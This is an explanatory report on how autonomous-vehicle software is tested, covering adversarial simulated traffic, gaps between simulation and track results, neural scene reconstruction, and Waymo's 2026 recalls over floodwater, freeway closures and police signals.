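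Their ordinary traffic comes from recordings of drivers in Michigan. At each second, a simulated vehicle can change lanes to the left or right, or choose one of 31 accelerations. The program picks among these as often as recorded drivers did in the same situation. To decide when to interfere, it rates each possible manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle:

criticality = chance of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic × chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car

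The program can't see inside the tested car, so it estimates the second factor with a surrogate, a simple model of how a car might respond. The vehicle with the highest total criticality becomes the attacker for that second. The probability that it chooses manoeuvre u is

q(u) = ε × P(u) + (1 − ε) × criticality(u) / total criticality

where ε is a number between zero and one. Suppose a vehicle has a 0.1% chance of cutting in, with a 10% chance of a crash if it does. It also has a 1% chance of braking hard, with a 0.1% chance of a crash. Cutting in accounts for 91% of the total criticality. With ε at 0.5, the attacker cuts in about 45% of the time, and each cut-in has a weight of about 1/455.

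The first term of the formula protects the estimate when the surrogate is wrong by keeping every ordinary manoeuvre possible and preventing any single ratio from exceeding 1/ε. With ε at 0.5, an altered decision can at most double the weight of a drive. Each 400-metre test contained fewer than two altered decisions on average.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars, one controlled by hand-written formulas and the other by a trained neural network. They compared how many tests each method needed before the margin of error, at 90% confidence, fell to 30% of the estimate:

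| | Car with formulas | Car with neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance per crash | 513,000 miles | 1.54 million miles |
| Tests needed in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed in adversarial traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

Both methods gave the same crash rate for each car, within the margin of error. For the second car, they also agreed on the rates of five types of collision. This is good evidence that the weights work, but the comparison is not very precise. The figures imply that the tests in ordinary traffic had produced only about 20 crashes per car when their estimates reached this margin.

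Uneven weights still made the tests less efficient. The second car crashed in 4.6% of adversarial tests, and if all those crashes had been weighted equally, about 620 tests would have been enough. The 6,000-fold reduction is also approximate. When Feng and colleagues repeated the adversarial tests ten times at each of three values of ε, the second car needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average.

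### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 program learned the danger of car-following situations and looked one second ahead to handle lane changes. City traffic is harder because danger can build up over many seconds and involve several vehicles. A neural network could learn when to attack, but almost every second of its training data would be uneventful.

Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by removing the uneventful states from the record of each drive and connecting the critical ones. If a vehicle starts drifting towards the tested car at step 40, nothing relevant happens until step 96, and the cars collide at step 97, the edited record goes straight from step 40 to step 96. The background vehicles train only on these shortened records.

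Training only on the critical steps lowers the variance of the training signal. Normally, the algorithm corrects the network once for every step after each drive, based on the action taken and how the drive ended. At a step where no action could have affected the outcome, the corrections average out to zero over many drives, but each one adds noise. Suppose a drive has 1,000 steps, of which 10 are critical, and every step adds the same amount of independent noise. Removing the other 990 leaves the average correction unchanged and cuts the variance by 99%, so the network needs about a hundredth as many drives to learn equally well.

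Better training also makes the crash estimate more precise, because a network that has learned which actions are dangerous can produce crashes whose weights vary less. If the method wrongly removes a state that mattered, the attackers learn less about how danger develops and the test becomes slower. But the estimate remains unbiased as long as every ordinary manoeuvre that could lead to a crash stays possible.

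The *Nature* paper reports that the trained traffic sped up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives a factor of 1,000 in its headline but a 99.99% reduction in miles in its text, which would be a factor of 10,000. The speedup varies from car to car because ordinary testing takes longer for cars that crash less often.

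### A real car among virtual traffic

The team also used this traffic to test a physical car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. They tested it on the motorway track at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti and at Mcity, the university's imitation town in Ann Arbor. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), the data behind the Mcity simulations came from a network of sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit.

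The tests used augmented reality, in which a real car drives on an otherwise empty track while a computer simulates the surrounding traffic. The simulator receives the car's position, and the car's software receives the positions of the virtual vehicles, so the car and the simulated traffic respond to each other. The steering, braking and road surface are real, but collisions with virtual vehicles cause no damage.

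Reducing the number of test miles matters more on a track than in simulation, because a physical car can't drive faster than real time. Estimating the crash rate of the first of the 2021 cars would take about 11 million miles in ordinary traffic but about 22,000 miles in adversarial traffic, which one car could cover in a few weeks.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the group released its simulator as open-source software. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones to the traffic. Each dangerous behaviour has a trigger and a probability. For example, a rear-end collision becomes possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower. Dense reinforcement learning adjusts how often these behaviours occur.

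The group also proposed a two-part safety test that independent examiners could run without access to a car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and Part II (2026) gives the results. The first part of the test, the Behavioral Competency Test, covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. The examiners exclude cases that would require harder braking than any recorded human driver managed. A car fails a skill if it collides even once. An earlier version of the paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), called this part the Driver Licensing Test.

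In simulation, Autoware passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. It handled cut-ins, traffic lights and pedestrians at crosswalks, usually very cautiously. But it hit pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks in 79% of runs, and oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane in 71%. On unprotected left turns, it collided in only 7 of 273 runs, so a short test could easily have missed this fault.

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses adversarial traffic to estimate a crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, which took 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, about 1,000 times that of Michigan's human drivers. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Autoware's count includes impacts below 5 mph, which human drivers often don't report, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

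The laps also showed specific faults. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes changed its planned path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also kept going when it had right of way, even if another driver was clearly not going to stop. At one junction, it stopped at a green light because it predicted that another vehicle would run a red light.

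On the physical track, a Lincoln running Autoware collided with virtual vehicles in several ways, including with a car that ran a red light. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all vehicles, in simulation and on the track, so its crash rate does not include failures to detect them. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 had to rely on its own cameras in a small version of the competency test. It avoided a robot-mounted dummy car and a dummy child in all ten cases, at about 20 mph. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, a car that fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all.

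The programme has also moved from testing to training. Mcity's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that adding near-misses to the simulated failures used for training improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in track tests. If Autoware's crash rate fell by 90%, it would still be about 100 times the human rate.

### Testing the claim that the estimate is unbiased

The crash estimates are unbiased for the crash rate in P, the simulated ordinary traffic. The slow method in the 2021 comparison used the same simulated traffic, so the agreement between the two methods shows that the weights were right but doesn't test whether the traffic was realistic.

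Feng and colleagues checked their traffic model by simulating 20,000 km of driving. The speeds and the gaps between vehicles closely matched the recordings, whereas two standard traffic models produced unnatural patterns. However, this check covered normal driving, and crashes depend on abnormal driving. The recordings included only dry motorways in daylight. No simulated vehicle could brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage in an emergency stop. Any manoeuvre that never appeared in the recordings had a probability of zero, and weighting can't recover crashes that begin with behaviour the model excludes.

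The 2026 tests deal with this partly by adding human error. At every time step, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembles official records. The simulated human drivers then have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the types and locations of crashes are similar to those in Ann Arbor.

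Liu and colleagues tuned the traffic to crash records, so this match is weaker evidence that the traffic is realistic than they take it to be. Different errors could also produce the same crash rate. Suppose drivers in one simulation often look away for half a second, while drivers in another rarely look away, but for three seconds. Both simulations could match the human crash rate. A self-driving car that reacts faster than a person might avoid most of the crashes in the first simulation but few in the second, so its estimated crash rate would depend on which simulation the tester chose. Simulating drivers who overlook another vehicle also can't represent every cause of a crash, such as a burst tyre or a load falling off a lorry.

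Some events are possible in the simulated traffic but too rare to appear in a short test. The program makes only one vehicle adversarial at a time, so it does less to raise the probability of a crash that requires two other drivers to make mistakes at the same moment. It may not raise the probability at all if the surrogate assigns the crash a probability of zero. Feng and colleagues point out that about 91.5% of deaths in American crashes in 2018 were in crashes of one or two vehicles. This supports making one vehicle adversarial at a time, but some serious accidents involve more vehicles. As in the example of the wrong-way driver, the estimate can be unbiased in theory and still too low in nearly every test.

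The weights in the 2026 tests are also harder to check than those of 2021. Liu and colleagues describe the attacker's behaviour as a weighted average of ordinary and dangerous manoeuvres, but their printed formula contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by 3,000, so the probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1. This may be just an error in the formula. If the software also left out the ordinary part, some dangerous manoeuvres could become impossible, which would bias the estimate.

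Autoware crashes so often that checking the weights directly would take fairly little simulation. At one crash per 330 miles, about 33,000 miles of unaltered simulated traffic would produce 100 crashes, enough to measure the rate without weights to a standard error of 10%.

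## Do failures found in simulation recur on a test track?

An engineer who finds a crash in simulation can check it by staging the same situation with a physical car on a closed track. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality a false alarm. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence, where the simulated car passes a test that the physical car would fail, is more dangerous.

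### A pedestrian who hesitates

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues looked for both errors at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. Their car was a Lincoln MKZ with a laser scanner, cameras and version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo software. They recorded the site's streets in detail and built a virtual copy for LGSVL, an open-source simulator that can also run Apollo.

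In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. They wrote it in Scenic, a programming language in which each free parameter of a scenario has a probability distribution. The program fixes the starting positions and the pedestrian's speed of 1 metre per second, and leaves three numbers open:

- how long after the car moves off the pedestrian starts walking (7 to 15 seconds)
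- how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres)
- how long the pedestrian stands still (1 to 3 seconds)

A toolkit called VerifAI drew values at random from these ranges, ran each test in LGSVL and calculated

ρ = smallest distance between car and pedestrian − 2.5 m

A test is unsafe if ρ falls to zero or below. The measure is rough because it uses the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so a pedestrian 0.4 metres in front of the car gets the same score as one about 1.5 metres from its side.

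Only 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Most of the unsafe tests that the track equipment could reproduce lay close together, and Fremont and colleagues chose two from this cluster (F1 and F2). They also chose three safe tests that lay near unsafe ones (M1 to M3) and two surrounded by other safe tests (S1 and S2).

On the track, a motor and pulley pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. The team managed 23 runs:

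| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Smallest distance on the track, by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 m |

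The tests that failed in simulation were unsafe in five of eight track runs (62.5%), and in one of these the car hit the dummy. The tests that passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%). If the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulation helped identify dangerous tests. The percentages are rough because there were few runs. With eight runs, the 95% confidence interval around 62.5% is about 24% to 91%.

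The experiment gives little information about false confidence, because about 98% of the simulated tests passed and only five of those were tried on the track. If 62.5% of the roughly 26 simulated failures would be unsafe on the track, that makes 16 dangerous settings. Fifteen runs can't rule out that 1.3% of the 1,268 simulated passes would also be unsafe there, which would add another 16 and mean that the simulation had missed half of the dangerous settings.

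### Why the track gave different results

Some of the disagreement comes from the track. Test F1 was unsafe in two of its four runs, so even a perfect simulator couldn't have predicted every outcome. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand.

To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the paths with dynamic time warping, which matches up the points on two paths and averages the gaps between them. The average gap between the track and the simulations was 0.9 to 1.4, in a mixed unit of metres and seconds. Between simulations of the same run, it was only 0.2 to 0.4, so chance variation accounts for only part of the gap between track and simulation.

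The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because LGSVL modelled a slight uphill slope poorly. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which could change its timing, and the simulated laser scanner and camera images did not exactly match real ones. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was good enough for proposing tests but not for guaranteeing how the real car would behave.

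The track runs still exposed faults in the software. In the collision, the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still, and Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the remaining one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

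### Running the same test ten times

Differences between identical simulations can be much larger than they were in LGSVL. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving software and ran each test ten times. They used 1,000 tests per combination, except for the slow Transfuser, which got 100. They checked whether the car stayed in its lane, kept clear of other vehicles and of fixed objects, and reached its destination. This table gives the least repeatable of these checks for each combination:

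| Simulator and driving software | Tests that passed on some runs and failed on others |
|---|---|
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several separate networks) | 6% |
| CARLA, built-in driver | 16% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one network from sensors to controls) | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 74% |

In one Pylot test, the car passed a cyclist safely on one run and hit the cyclist on another. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 unrepeatable tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the street vanished from under the car. In the others, the car's controls became unstable or small differences in timing changed the outcome. They argue that engineers should investigate such tests rather than discard them, because a car that hits a cyclist on one run in ten may have a real fault.

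Repeatability in simulation remains a problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found a third of driving scenarios in CARLA to be potentially unrepeatable.

If a test fails on a share p of its runs, two runs give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is half the time at p = 0.5. A study that runs each test once in simulation and once on a track therefore counts some random variation as a difference between the two. A single run can also miss failures. Amini and colleagues found 19 Pylot tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each test ten times.

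### The same test in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a pedestrian warning system called PeVi in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene had one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, a genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to bring the two as close together as possible. The search produced 400 dangerous scenarios per simulator. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

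Borg and colleagues then ran each scenario in the other simulator. Only 78 of the 229 PreScan failures (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi detected the pedestrian in another 45, and in the other 106 the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. Of the 236 Pro-SiVIC failures, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan.

Results from the two simulators also led to different explanations for PeVi's failures. PeVi failed when the car was going faster than 72 km/h, and this was the only conclusion that held in both simulators. An engineer with only PreScan could not have known which of its other patterns to trust. The study doesn't show which simulator was closer to reality, because Borg and colleagues did not test a physical car.

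### A small car and its virtual copy

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, made many more physical comparisons by using a car one-sixteenth of normal size. The car followed an 11-metre indoor track at walking pace, and they built a virtual copy of both. They trained three steering networks to keep the car on the track, then disturbed the camera images with blur, noise, simulated fog and other effects. For each combination of network, effect and strength, they ran one lap in simulation and one on the physical track.

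Stocco and colleagues scored each lap by how badly the car left the track and how early. The physical and virtual cars' scores matched in 165 of 285 pairs of laps, or 58%. The physical car did worse in 76 pairs and the virtual car in 44, so the simulation was more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical track. This is far higher than the one in 15 at GoMentum, but Stocco and colleagues had chosen disturbances meant to make the networks fail.

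Each network had two versions, one trained on laps of the virtual track and one on laps of the physical track. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference in training rather than from the simulator. Some is probably chance, since there was only a single lap of each.

Stocco and colleagues also found a way to catch most of the false passes with about half as many physical tests. They measured each network's uncertainty about its steering in simulation, and selected for the physical track only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty. These tests caught 21 of the 25 failures.

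### What a closed track can reveal

A simulation can mislead in at least four ways, and a closed track reveals only some of them:

| Error in the simulation | Example | Does a closed track reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics | The simulated Lincoln turns too sharply | Yes, at the speeds and on the surfaces available there |
| Wrong sensor images | The simulated laser scanner returns too few points | Mostly, although a dummy is not a person and the weather is whatever it is that day |
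| Wrong behaviour of others | The pedestrian pauses for a fixed time, whatever the car does | No, because the dummy follows the same script |
| Missing kinds of event | Nobody wrote a scenario in which a load falls off a lorry | No, unless someone thinks of staging it |

Agreement between simulation and track tests is weaker evidence than it looks. At GoMentum, both tests used the same scripted pedestrian, and only observing real traffic can show how often people would behave differently. Mcity's augmented-reality tests provide even less evidence than ordinary track tests because they bypass the car's sensors.

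Researchers rarely trace how one kind of error leads to another. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported measurements of more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only image realism can't show whether better images would have changed a test result.

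### Simulators built from recordings

Newer simulators reduce the second kind of error by reconstructing scenes from recorded drives. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes NuRec, which turns a car's recordings into a 3D scene made of many small, soft-edged coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim uses these scenes to render what the cameras would have seen if the car had taken a slightly different path.

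AlpaSim's images are accurate only close to the original route, so it keeps the car within 4 metres of that route on either side, according to *Argus* (2026). The scenes are also short, at about 20 seconds in one part of AlpaSim's 2026 challenge and 5.5 seconds in the other. *Lao Siji* (2026) says that the other road users in the longer scenes replay the recording. AlpaSim's images may be far more realistic than LGSVL's, but the traffic in these scenes does not react to the car.

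NVIDIA reports that adding AlpaSim's simulated drives to road data reduced the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83%, the strongest published figure on how AlpaSim relates to the road. At 83%, an estimate is as precise as one from about six times as many road miles. This doesn't mean that AlpaSim's scores match real driving. A standard way to reduce variance uses simulated results to correct for a lucky or unlucky sample of real drives, and it requires only that simulated and real results rise and fall together. If NVIDIA used this method, the 83% would imply a correlation of at least 0.91, but a simulator that always showed half the real number of crashes could have a correlation of 1.

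Other recent checks are less direct. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested 83 driving programs with a faster method that uses images rendered in advance. Its scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores from a conventional simulator, but that comparison was with another simulator, not the road. *Dash2Sim* (2026) replays the human driver's own path through scenes built from dashcam videos of roadworks. All these drives ended without incident, so the simulator should score them well. This check can show whether the simulator fails good driving, but not whether it passes bad driving, because it includes no bad driving.

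*Cam2Sim* (2026) comes closer to the GoMentum experiment. It compares a research car's drive along a public street with parked cars and three bends to two simulations of that street, one conventional and one with reconstructed images. This comparison can show how much the reconstructed images improve on ordinary graphics, but a drive on a single quiet street can't show how the software would behave in a near-crash.

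### When a search finds the simulator's mistakes

All these errors matter more when an algorithm chooses the tests, because an algorithm searching for crashes is rewarded whether the fault is in the driving software or the simulator.

Suppose the smallest gap between car and pedestrian averages 6 metres across all settings of a scenario, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The simulator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and both follow bell curves. In the tests where the simulated gap is zero, the true gap averages

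6 − 6 × 2² / (2² + 1²) = 1.2 metres

so many of the simulated collisions would be near-misses in reality. Selecting tests by their simulated results has this effect even if the program drew them at random, as VerifAI did at GoMentum. A search makes it worse, because it concentrates on whatever has produced failures so far. If the simulator is badly wrong in one small corner of the scenario, random tests will seldom land there, but a search may find that corner and return hundreds of crashes from it.

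Such a search might explain why only 34% of the failures found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, since many of them depended on details that Pro-SiVIC doesn't share. This doesn't always happen, as 90% of the failures found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan.

Stocco and colleagues also attacked the camera images, using an algorithm to calculate the smallest change that would make a network steer the wrong way. The simulated car did worse than the physical one in 16 of 36 pairs and never did better. One network failed eight of 12 attacks in simulation and none on the physical track. With ordinary blur and noise, the physical car had more often done worse. Stocco and colleagues think the attacks work better in simulation because its clean images are more predictable. They calculated a separate attack for each version of a network, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether an attack transfers.

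Tuning driving software to score well in a simulator can also produce false confidence. Lao Siji's developers, who adapted the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, chose their training method and final model by comparing scores on a set of scenes in the AlpaSim simulator. The challenge then ranks entries on scenes that the developers haven't seen. This guards against memorisation, but a model that had learned to exploit an error in AlpaSim would still score well because the challenge uses the same simulator.

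Testing in several simulators is a partial safeguard. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a small driving model that scored higher in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's own Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, after less than a day of training on about 1,800 hours of public data. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours. The small model's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes, which could explain some of its lead. But KE:SAI also ran the same model, without retuning, on five other benchmarks and got competitive results on all of them.

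The same idea can make a search for crashes more reliable. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two simulators and gave priority to failures that occurred in both. The combined results predicted failures in a third simulation, a close copy of a physical car, better than either simulator's results alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses agreement between simulators to guide the search. This filters out errors specific to one simulator, but not errors that all of them share, such as pedestrians who never react. It can also filter out real failures. If Borg and colleagues had kept only the failures that occurred in both simulators, they would have discarded 151 of PreScan's 229, and without a physical test we can't know how many of those were real.

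## Waymo: generated scenarios and the failures of 2026

Waymo tests its driving software in simulation and then uses it to carry passengers without a human driver, so failures on the road give some idea of what the testing missed. In 2026 the company issued recalls over a flooded road, closed freeway lanes and a police officer's hand signals, all of which a simulator could have included.

### Reconstructed crashes and staged conflicts

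One way Waymo tests its software is to simulate crashes that people caused, with the software driving one of the vehicles. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They simulated each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers, and some crashes twice, once for each driver. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, it avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. In the other three, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

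The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because Waymo's software can't be impaired by alcohol and is designed to obey traffic lights. Every crash in the set began with a human error, so these simulations also can't reveal mistakes that only software makes.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, which tests how the software responds to someone else's mistake. The scenarios come from human crash data, Waymo's own test driving and engineers' judgement. Waymo stages some of them on a closed track and builds simulations from the recorded sensor data. It then compares the software with a model of a sober human driver who is always looking at the danger. Like PAIRED's antagonist, this model driver gives some indication of which crashes were avoidable.

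The collision-avoidance tests cover conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent braking or swerving. A car creates the danger itself when it drives into floodwater or a closed lane, so Waymo needs other tests to catch those failures.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further so that it also generates lidar data, the distance measurements a laser scanner would produce. The driving software can therefore receive both camera images and lidar data from a scene that no Waymo car has recorded.

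Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** The scene changes according to how the simulated car drives. Waymo can take a recorded drive in which its car gave way and check whether it could safely have gone first.
- **Scene layout.** Engineers can change the road, the traffic signals, and the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- **Language.** A written prompt can change the weather or the time of day, or describe a completely new scene.

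The first control makes the simulation closed-loop, and the other two set its free parameters. Waymo describes engineers choosing these settings and doesn't mention an algorithm that searches for settings on which the software fails. As announced, the World Model therefore builds levels, but engineers or a separate algorithm must choose which ones are worth building.

The main advantage of Waymo's model over reconstructed scenes is that the simulated car can travel far from the recorded route. AlpaSim has to keep the car close to that route, whereas Waymo reports that its model stays realistic on completely different routes because it generates whatever the recording lacks. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes lidar data, and a more efficient version can run longer scenes.

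The announcement supports these claims with examples, including a tornado, an elephant, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a suburban cul-de-sac under floodwater with furniture floating in it. Waymo doesn't say how many generated scenarios it has run, how often the software failed in them, or how many faults it fixed as a result. It also gives no measurements comparing the generated lidar data with real data. That comparison matters especially for floods, because still water can reflect a laser beam away from the scanner. A generated flood could therefore have realistic camera images but inaccurate lidar data.

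### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Earlier that month, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car in the same city.

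Waymo responded with a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The company owns them all, so it carries out a recall by changing their software or operating limits itself, not by sending them back to a garage. It reports the defect and the remedy to NHTSA. These reports are the most direct public record of the failures, although Waymo writes them. A recall covers every vehicle running the affected software, not just those that failed.

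In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the flood, Waymo describes the defect: on higher-speed roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The sensors therefore detected at least part of the hazard, and the fault lay in the car's response, which depended on the speed of the road. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank.

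A simple calculation shows how a car could respond correctly on a slow street and wrongly on a fast road. Suppose the software thinks there is a probability p that the water is impassable. Driving into impassable water has a cost D, and stopping for harmless water has a cost S. Stopping is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + D)

Let D be 100. On a quiet street, a needless stop does little harm, so let S be 1. The car should then stop if p is above about 1%. On a fast road, a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision, so let S be 25, which raises the threshold to 20%. A car that puts the probability at 10% would stop on the quiet street but not on the fast road. Waymo hasn't said that its software works this way. Driving into water is also more dangerous at speed, so D should be higher on the fast road. But if the software overestimates the risk of stopping, or underestimates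 the chance that the water is deep, it will make this kind of mistake only on faster roads.

The flooded cul-de-sac in Waymo's announcement differs from the San Antonio road in speed, which was the condition that mattered. Nobody drives through a cul-de-sac at 40 mph. If Waymo tested its software there, the car may well have stopped, and the test would not have revealed a problem on faster roads. Being able to generate a flood doesn't mean that anyone has tested one on a faster road.

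Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Ten conditions with four possible values each, such as the weather, the type of road and the speed limit, give over a million combinations. The flood fault apparently depended on only two conditions, floodwater and the speed limit. Ten conditions have just 720 pairs of values, and each scenario covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair. These scenarios would include the faulty pair only if both floodwater and the speed limit were among the ten conditions. The depth of the water and the software's confidence in what it had detected may also have mattered, and covering combinations of more conditions would take more scenarios.

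The test must also count driving into deep water as a failure, because a check that detects only collisions would pass a car that did so slowly and hit nothing. The car detected the water, so the test may not have needed realistic images. A much simpler simulator could have exposed the same fault by giving the driving software the input "possible deep water ahead".

As an immediate remedy, Waymo restricted its cars' operational design domain. From April 20, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. These restrictions did not correct how the cars responded to water, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

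### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

The next recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 cases of cars entering construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix (one on April 11 and five on April 19), where cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo also mentions "other events" without describing them, so 13 is a minimum.

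The two groups had partly different causes. In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise the closure. In the Bay Area, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Giving too much priority to other hazards is a fault of response, as in the flood, and a test with cones and no other hazard might never reveal it.

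Waymo had restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events and made changes that included better recognition of closures, but the Bay Area events still happened. It then restricted freeway driving again and, on June 16, began to install new software that better recognised construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving started to resume on June 25, and by June 29 every driverless car had the update.

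Seven cars made this mistake on one day, which also shows how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. One person who misreads a row of cones doesn't affect how the next person reads it, but cars with the same software can repeat the same error wherever the same conditions occur. A single missed scenario is therefore more serious for a fleet, though one correct fix can also help every car.

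### Closed lanes, police signals and a freeway ban

The problem continued after the June fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned an officer directing traffic at an intersection.

| Report filed in 2026 | Vehicles | Failure | Events described | Remedy |
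|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final fix to follow |
| June 17 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | 13 | Software update, completed June 29 |
| November 19 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 | No freeway driving, with a final fix to follow |
| November 19 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for an officer's hand signals | 1 collision | Software update, completed November 6 |

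Accounts of the closed-lane events disagree on dates. Waymo's filing lists eight events between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the filing then describes a November 6 update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, followed by three more entries into closed lanes a few days later. Rivers dates those three to November 9. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

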